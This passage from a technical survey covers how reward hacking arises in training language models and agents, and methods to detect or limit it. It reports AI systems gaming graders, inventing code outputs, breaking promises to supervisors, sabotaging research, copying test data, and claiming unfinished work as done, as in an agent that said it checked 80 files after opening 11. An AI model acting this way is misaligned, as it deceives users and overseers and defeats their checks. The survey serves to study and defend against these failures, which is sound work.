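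In the same study, Egashira and colleagues explain why rewarding the word "python" destroyed a model's arithmetic while rewarding "Certainly" only held it back. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still solved the problem, but one that learned to mention Python wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. They found that the harm from such a trigger depended largely on how often the starting model already used it and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average by the true measure.

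### Applying the check to text and agent graders

These results suggest the procedure proposed below for testing graders of text and of agents that use software. Studies have tested parts of it, but none has tested all of it on an ordinary language-model judge and then trained a policy to see whether the predictions held.

The developer would start by sampling attempts from the policy they intend to train, since its own failures are the ones that training will make more or less common. An end-state check or a careful person would label them by type. Suppose an airline's refund agent makes 200 attempts, and a judge that reads only the conversation scores them (the numbers are invented):

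| Outcome | Attempts | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 60 | 0.90 |
| Claims a refund that was never made | 20 | 0.85 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 10 | 0.70 |
| Gives up | 110 | 0.20 |
| All | 200 | 0.50 |

The judge ranks correct refunds above every kind of failure, but the second and third rows score above the overall mean, so the rule predicts that both will grow.

For a language model, the overall mean can mislead, because training often compares several answers to the same request. If false claims occur only on easy requests, where other attempts average 0.90, then a score of 0.85 is below the competition even though it is far above 0.50. It is better to make the comparison separately for each request and then average:

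pressure towards a failure = average over requests of [its share × (its mean score − mean score of all attempts at that request)]

Shapira and colleagues derive this quantity. Under weak optimisation, a positive value means that the failure will become more common overall. The quantity also shows that a failure the policy almost never produces will increase slowly at first.

A failure that grows slowly at first can still become common, so the developer should also test failures the policy hasn't produced yet. These should include empty submissions, because some judges pass them. Suppose blank answers make up 0.1% of attempts and score 1.0, while everything else scores 0.2. The ideal policy would submit blank answers about 0.2% of the time with β at 1, but about 75% of the time with β at 0.1. Blank answers would barely change the average score over the policy's current attempts, so the developer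 should count any empty submission that passes as a separate fault.

Hard negatives are more work to write. One way is to take a correct attempt and break a single condition, so that the refund goes to another card or the customer receives it twice. Another is to keep the work and change the request, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment. If a summary of one contract scores nearly as well when the request names a different contract, the judge isn't checking which contract the summary covers. Nobody has shown how well scores on such artificial cases predict what a trained policy will do, so they should only supplement the policy's own failures.

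The developer should then report the results separately for each type of failure, because an average can hide a type that the grader always misses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested an open-source maths checker on 60 answers that should have failed, and the checker accepted 10 of them, or 17%. All 10 were of one type, in which the right number appears in the text but the response never marks it as the final answer, and the checker accepted every answer of that type. Whether those answers deserve to fail depends on how strict the task is, which is also easier to see from the separate figures. In the same study, a checker for structured data accepted none of 80 bad cases, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The developer should therefore also report how many cases the grader could parse and how many correct answers it rejected.

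Small samples limit what such a report can show, as they do with robot videos. To show that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of false refund claims, a tester would need to give it about 300 false claims, and the judge would have to reject them all.

A grader's test results also go out of date as the policy changes. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to choose which attempts to recheck with a stronger grader while a model trains on coding tasks, and uses a statistic from a frozen copy of the model to predict how training will go. The prediction failed in two cases. One way of choosing attempts improved the statistic but gave worse results in training, and hacking spread beyond the problems where few attempts had passed under one way of correcting the reward. A developer should expect to sample and label attempts again partway through training, and whenever the grader's prompt or the policy's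 tasks change.

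## Training methods that make real completion pay

Most of the fixes so far work with only one kind of grader. Master-RM trains a text judge to reject empty answers, Rubric Dropout needs a list of criteria, and the re-rendered reward needs a simulator. Other training methods depend less on the kind of grader. Some change when the grader scores the work, add an opponent that looks for faults, or have the model report on its own work. Others don't remove the undeserved reward but try to limit what the model learns from it.

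### Feedback after the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution can rate the conversation immediately, but finds out whether the television has 8K only after buying it. A chatbot that earns reward from the immediate rating therefore gains by raising the shopper's hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after the purchase. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people make bad ones for the sake of training would be hard to justify, so a language model simulates what happens next:

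1. A simulated shopper questions the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features and the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement.
4. The shopper compares this service with another chatbot response, and training favours the preferred one.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3, so the shopper has to predict the outcome, and that prediction depends on what the chatbot said. A developer can prevent the simulator's prediction from depending on it by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, since the chatbot's wording can't influence its errors. This slightly overstates the protection, because the wording still influences what the shopper buys. If the simulator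 overrates one brand, the chatbot can earn reward by steering people towards it.

The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 simulated comparisons per task and scored how well each shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that missed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight ratings, but this true score rose only with hindsight ratings and fell below zero with immediate ones.

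They then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

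A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The study covers only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, but the differences in the other rows are large. But people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so this kind of feedback would not reveal a chatbot that talks shoppers out of good purchases.

Hindsight addresses the first of the three causes of false credit, missing evidence, but it doesn't help if the requirement itself leaves something out. Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. After training with hindsight only on shopping, a model's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. Shopping is an easy case, however, because one fact settles whether the purchase was good. Career advice might take years to prove wrong, and a simulator would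 have to guess how it turned out.

### A separate reward for admitting failure

A model often has evidence about its own work that the grader lacks. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to obtain that evidence by asking the model for a second output after its main answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including implied ones, and reports whether it met each one. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lower that reward by admitting that it cheated.

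Suppose a refund agent tells a customer the money is on its way, although the payment call failed. The main grader may accept this claim and give full reward. The agent can then also earn the confession reward by reporting the failed call. Making up a consistent story instead would usually take more effort, and the judge might still reject it.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations outside the training set that were designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Many of the missed confessions seemed to be honest mistakes in which the model didn't recognise that it had done anything wrong, and confessions can't reveal failures of that kind.

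Confessions address missing evidence, and sometimes an incomplete description, since the model may list a requirement that the grader's rubric omits. But they don't stop the fake refund from earning its reward. Deducting points from the main answer whenever the model confesses would penalize honesty, so training would teach the model to confess less. It is safer to use confessions to find faults in the grader and then fix the grader.

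### Paying an opponent to find the fault

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A debater earns reward by winning, so training encourages it to point out any flaw the judge might overlook. This mainly helps with loose matching. It can also supply missing evidence if the debaters can quote material the judge hasn't seen.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long stories. The debaters had the story, while the judges saw only the arguments, along with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to win such debates, and their judge became more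 accurate. The judge's accuracy did not improve when they trained a single model to persuade it without an opponent. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in much the same position, with one persuasive argument and three minutes to check it.

A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, and the honest debater may be unable to find a wrong one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose having one debater split up the claim and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. This result is about ideal play, which a trained model may fall well short of.

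Prover-verifier training deliberately produces misleading work and trains a verifier on it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a large model school maths problems with known answers and told it to act as either a helpful or a sneaky prover. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people given little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

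The sneaky prover in effect generates hard negatives, and it adapts as the verifier improves, which a fixed set of test cases can't do. But it has no reliable reward when nobody can tell which solutions are wrong.

### Grading the steps

A student who makes two errors that cancel out gets full marks from a grader who sees only the answer. Process grading scores each step instead. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that the two approaches led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school maths, but that reducing faulty reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among the right answers from their best models, 3.4% came from faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

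Step grading helps most when the procedure is part of what the requester wants, as when an airline requires confirmation before a cancellation, because grading only the result would miss part of the task. It also helps when each step is easier to check than the result, because the steps then provide evidence that the work was done. But if the grader judges steps by how sensible they sound, the policy can learn to produce steps that only sound sensible.

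*RightDiff* (2026) shows this happening as a judge is trained to compare two responses, write down the differences that matter and name a winner. When the researchers rewarded only the choice of winner, the judge earned about as much outcome reward as before, but over 200 training steps the differences it listed drifted away from the right ones. Adding a separate reward for good reasons didn't fix this, because the judge could still earn it with plausible commentary on the wrong choice. Without a limit on how many differences it could list, the judge padded the list to gain points.

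These results suggest paying for reasons only when the verdict is right, and capping how much they can earn. A developer could do the same for an agent's work:

reward = outcome × (1 + process score)

where the outcome is 1 for finished work and 0 otherwise, and the process score runs from 0 to 1. Beautiful steps that lead nowhere earn nothing. This has a price, because robots learned faster from partial credit than from a plain pass or fail, and the formula removes partial credit. It also requires a good outcome check, without which a false pass collects the process points as well.

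Partial credit can teach an agent to take unnecessary steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's reward functions often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. If a refund agent earns points for opening the customer's file, it may learn to open files it doesn't need. A step deserves its own reward only if somebody would want it done even when it didn't help complete the task.

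### Limiting what a model learns from a hack

Subtracting reward for hacks that a monitor recognises makes the monitor part of the grader, so a policy can get more reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which policies have escaped such judges, including making errors too subtle to notice and impersonating the judge.

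Their alternative, GRAFT, adds a removable set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only those parameters, and the developer deletes them at the end. In the experiments, this could prevent hacking, including hacks the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. Plausibly, the removable part becomes good at cheating in general, so the rest of the model learns less from undetected cheating. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors.

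Inoculation prompting is even simpler to implement. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the hack, such as "make these tests pass by any means". The model still special-cases the tests and is still rewarded, but because it is doing what it was told, training is less likely to turn it into a model that cheats against instructions. The developer removes the instruction before release.

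*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations, and in some cases sabotaged research. Telling the model in one line of the training prompt that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

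Inoculation prompting therefore addresses none of the three causes. The grader is as easy to fool as before, and a developer who needs finished work still has to fix the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the method a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* extends the idea, tentatively proposing that developers choose in advance a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking for a model to develop if its training turns out to be flawed.

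### Models that learn what the grader wants

All these methods assume that better rewards will produce better behaviour, but a model can also learn about the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. A game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any idea that a grader exists. A model that could hard-code the answers to a test, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking without hacking, and its work looks perfectly good.

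That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
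2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The documents describe a grader whose preferences conflict with somebody else's, because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too and adopt them to be helpful. Models sometimes recognised preferences stated in the prompt as a test, so the researchers avoided stating them there.

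The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when users prefer it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the rates are 80% and 40%, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.41) = 1.79. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

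They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest stage to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

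Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

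The late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already believed this, but learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it greatly. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

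Training a model to hack rewards had an even stronger effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader on one coding style was 33 percentage points, and it was 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the o3 result, such as later versions being better at absorbing documents, or reasoning for longer and so remembering more of them. They found none that accounted for the change. But the result comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or too little knowledge of its own situation, to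 develop a view of its grader. The effect is therefore worth testing for, but a developer can't assume that every model will show it.

### Varied training

Adding more kinds of task to training may help, because a trick that fools one grader may fail with the next, but it could also encourage models to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

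Suppose, for example, that a developer spreads 1,000 training updates evenly across 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has one. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can succeed in every environment, so it has 1,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. Real skill also carries over between tasks, so varied training should strengthen it too. Which of the two grows faster depends on how often each earns reward, and false credit favours reward-seeking.

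A trait can spread during training without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. The rule that predicted the spread of wrong-drawer attempts is a special case of this equation. In the study's simulations, traits became more common if they tended to occur alongside good actions and rarer if they tended to occur alongside bad ones. A trait that never appeared could not spread. So a developer should look for reward-seeking early in training, while it is still rare, and avoid tasks in which it earns more reward than honest work does.

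### Costs and requirements

The methods differ most in how much somebody has to know about the true outcome.

| Method | Main extra cost | Knowledge of the outcome needed | Evidence beyond the training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | Simulating a decision and its result | Whether the decision met the need | Better scores on unrelated honesty tests |
| Confessions | A second output and a second judge | Enough to tell whether the report is honest | Worked in situations outside the training set |
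| Debate | Several long arguments per question | None in principle, since the judge decides | Mostly reading questions of one kind |
| Prover-verifier training | Repeated training of two models | Correct answers to the training problems | New deceptive solutions, but all in school maths |
| Step grading | Labels for many steps | Whether each step is sound | Little against a policy that imitates good steps |
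| GRAFT | A monitor and removable parameters | Which attempts are recognisable hacks | Prevented hacks the monitor missed, in small models |
| Inoculation prompting | One line in the training prompt | Which hacks are likely | Less misbehaviour in unrelated situations |

Inoculation prompting takes the least work to apply, but it still gives full reward to work the grader wrongly accepts. A developer who can establish the true outcome for only a few hundred tasks could combine several of the other methods, using confessions to find where the grader fails and checking true outcomes there. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods keeps working on a capable model that has information about which method its developer is using. Højmark and colleagues' results make this the most important thing to test, because a model that tracks its grader will also track these fixes.

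## Comparing reward with real success during training

Once training starts, the reward can't show whether the policy is getting better at the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a search agent trained on an F1 reward, which typically measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

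To catch this, a developer needs a reference check that never enters the reward. The basic procedure is:

1. Before training, choose the reference check and a fixed set of tasks that the policy won't train on.
2. Save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, and score its attempts with both the training grader and the reference check.
3. If the reward keeps rising over several checkpoints and the reference score doesn't, read the attempts on which the two disagree.
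4. Return to the checkpoint with the best reference score, then either stop there or repair the grader and continue.

The plot of perceived against true success for SOLE-R1 makes the same comparison between finished policies.

A gap between the two scores can also come from overfitting, where the policy adapts too closely to the training tasks. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained agents to repair machine-learning code under three schedules, and in all three, long training eventually lowered scores on held-out tasks, which the study describes as overfitting. To distinguish overfitting from a policy that is fooling the grader, a developer can also run the reference check on the training tasks. If real success holds up there and falls only on new tasks, overfitting is the more likely cause. If it falls on the training tasks too while the reward rises, the grader is at fault. One *BuggyMLE* schedule also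 changed graders partway through, so its rewards before and after the change aren't comparable.

Small test sets can hide a decline. With 300 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a single 2-point drop could easily be chance. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also favours lucky checkpoints. To avoid reporting that luck as progress, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) used one set of 150 tasks to choose a checkpoint, then measured the final result on 945 others.

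### Why success rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward before real quality drops. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

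They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

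Random noise in the grader can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy produces less familiar outputs.

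Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold reward. A KL penalty did not, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point.

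*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, so developers can't avoid the problem by removing the reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model,

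true gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons can support a K of about 7.6, and a million can support about 14.5. Moving further brings no more benefit and risks a decline. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only about 38%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern closely, though they selected or reweighted answers and did not run full reinforcement learning.

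All these studies use a model as the gold standard, and a policy can fool that model too. In the runs where Liu and colleagues saw this happen, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A sudden jump is a good reason to read some answers. The researchers inspected 100 from one policy, and all used the same trick.

A developer who waits for success to fall can also miss a growing harm. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, wrong-drawer failures rose along with success, and some successful attempts also disturbed the wrong drawer. The share of all attempts, successful or not, that disturbed the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 when the reward measured true completion. Each serious kind of failure needs its own curve, which should include harm done during successful attempts.

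### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked their two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench cases, using GPT-4.1 to score the responses. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing 25% of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak grader's reward was at or near its highest value at the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop.

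The exploitation rate also revealed the problem, but running the panel behind it at every checkpoint is expensive. The researchers therefore looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measured how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The **self-internalisation gap** is

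gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric]

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, the policy answers ordinary questions more as it would if it were given the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak grader, the gap peaked partway through training, always within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and then levelled off or fell. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap worked well as a signal for when to stop, though stopping late lowered the panel's score only slightly.

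The gap could mislead, because it would also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble the ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two weak-grader runs, and the panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers stayed high and stable. The gap could also mislead if a model can't use a rubric, since it would presumably be small from the start. The correlations may also look stronger than they should, because any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate.

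A more serious limit is that the gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. If the rubric leaves something out, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse. This happened in the strong-grader medical run, where the gap continued to improve although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The gap can therefore help a developer decide when to stop, but it can't replace a reference check independent of the rubric.

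### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy began to exploit its grader, which makes it hard to test a warning system. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment that solves this by adding a known flaw to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer shows a chosen habit

The four habits were using particular words, closing with friendly phrases, praising the answer, and following a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each habit separately, once on general instructions and once on HealthBench. They kept the ordinary judge's score as the reference.

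They dated the onset of hacking to the point where the two scores had clearly separated and the habit was common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the onset that came up most often. Six of the eight runs developed hacking:

| Habit | Training tasks | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
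| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the habit appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the habit was more common in bad answers. Habits that accompanied good answers tended to take hold earlier, probably because training reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the absence of problems in the first few hundred steps doesn't prove that a grader is safe.

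Once the habit appeared, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with a fixed format, which was hard for the model to produce even when asked. A developer who tests checkpoints only every few hundred steps may not notice the habit until it is well established.

The choice of reference check matters too. Training on general instructions with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7% to 23.7%. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who used only Arena-Hard would have missed the drop.

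Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the onset of hacking from the training logs. It could read the tasks, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the ordinary judge's separate score. It compared early and late answers, guessed what habit had developed, and searched for the step where the habit began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the onset by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same underlying model, also found hacking in all six but missed the onset by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples from fixed steps missed the hacking in three runs.

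This result is encouraging at about five cents per run, but the test was fairly easy. Each run had only one planted bias. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had complete logs from finished training runs, in which the late answers made the habit obvious. It was better at identifying when a habit began than what the habit was. In one HealthBench run, it blamed longer answers, although the planted bias rewarded particular words.

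### Larger models and images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models learn the real task instead of a trick. They used Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the reference check and marked answers that seemed to exploit the reward.

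The study describes three kinds of hacking. In decision hacking, the model makes the choice that the reward favours, such as refusing a harmless question. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to collect points for visual evidence without really using the image. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depended on little more than whether the model refused. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. A model unsure whether a question is risky therefore scores better on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one in three. The reward also ignored whether an answer was correct, so an empty reply to a harmless question earned about as much as a good one.

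A second reward added points for words in common with a reference answer, and a third also gave points for naming things in the image. The table shows the share of answers that the reference model marked as hacking:

| Model size | Outcome only | With reference answer | With reference answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
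| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but most of the improvement under the outcome-only reward came below 8 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with that reward still gave worse answers than before reinforcement learning on 54.9% of the questions. With the reference answer added, its average quality improved slightly, but 26.4% of its answers got worse. Developers should therefore track how many tasks got worse as well as the average.

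The researchers also calculated a "newly rewarded failure rate", the share of hacking among answers that earned more reward than the model's earlier answer to the same question. In several runs this exceeded the overall hacking rate, which suggests that the reward favoured bad answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures, but the measure doesn't quite show that, because the earlier answer might have been a hack too. Counting the questions where a good answer turned into a bad one would be more direct.

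Rewarding image keywords increased hacking at every model size. On a separate set of questions about charts, having Qwen3-VL-235B check the visual evidence instead reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers see this as proof that a reliable check of the evidence helps, but the task changed along with the check. Qwen3-VL-235B also both supplied part of the reward and judged the result, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that model scores highly. The main results also come from one family of models and rely on an AI judge.

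### Two scorers for the same task

A single test can make the same comparison if it has two scorers, one that is easy to game and one that is robust. A small experiment in 2026 shows how this might work for a coding assistant. The user gave the assistant a prompt for a spam classifier that was right about 75% of the time, along with its test messages, and asked for about ten new and varied examples to add to the prompt. An assistant could raise the test score by copying the test messages into the prompt. The easy-to-game scorer would measure accuracy on those messages, while the robust one checks whether the added examples are new.

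Each of four models made 20 attempts. After each attempt, the user complained that some examples looked identical to the test messages and asked for new ones.

| Model | Copied test messages | Disclosed the copying | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

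The models were not the newest available. Each made only 20 attempts, so a model that never copied in those attempts could still have a true copying rate of up to about 14%. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote some examples that closely followed the pattern of the test messages without repeating them.

The experiment counted copying but did not yet measure the gap between the two kinds of score. That would require running each revised classifier on the visible test messages and on new ones:

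gap = accuracy on the visible messages − accuracy on new messages

If accuracy rose from 75% to 95% on the visible messages but only from 75% to 78% on new ones, the gap would be 17 points. A developer could run this test at every checkpoint to see whether the gap grows. Honest examples might account for some of the gap, since those written with the visible messages in mind may help most on those messages. The developer would therefore also need to measure the gap for examples known to be honest.

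## Judging whether an agent has finished its task

An AI agent usually ends a job with a message about what it did, and a busy user may check nothing else. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, retells a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files and told it to check each one, flag any issues and fix what it could. Claude Code reported all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

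An end-state check can expose a claim like this, but somebody has to write one for each kind of task, and people now give agents far more kinds of work than there are checks for. The usual substitute is a language-model judge that reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent finished. That record normally includes the agent's account of its work, which can mislead the judge as easily as it misleads the user.

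### How often agents claim unfinished work

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight recent models. The agents failed in 1,730 of the runs. A program searched the last message of each failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. It labeled a message with only claims a false success, one with only admissions an honest failure, and the rest ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

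| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
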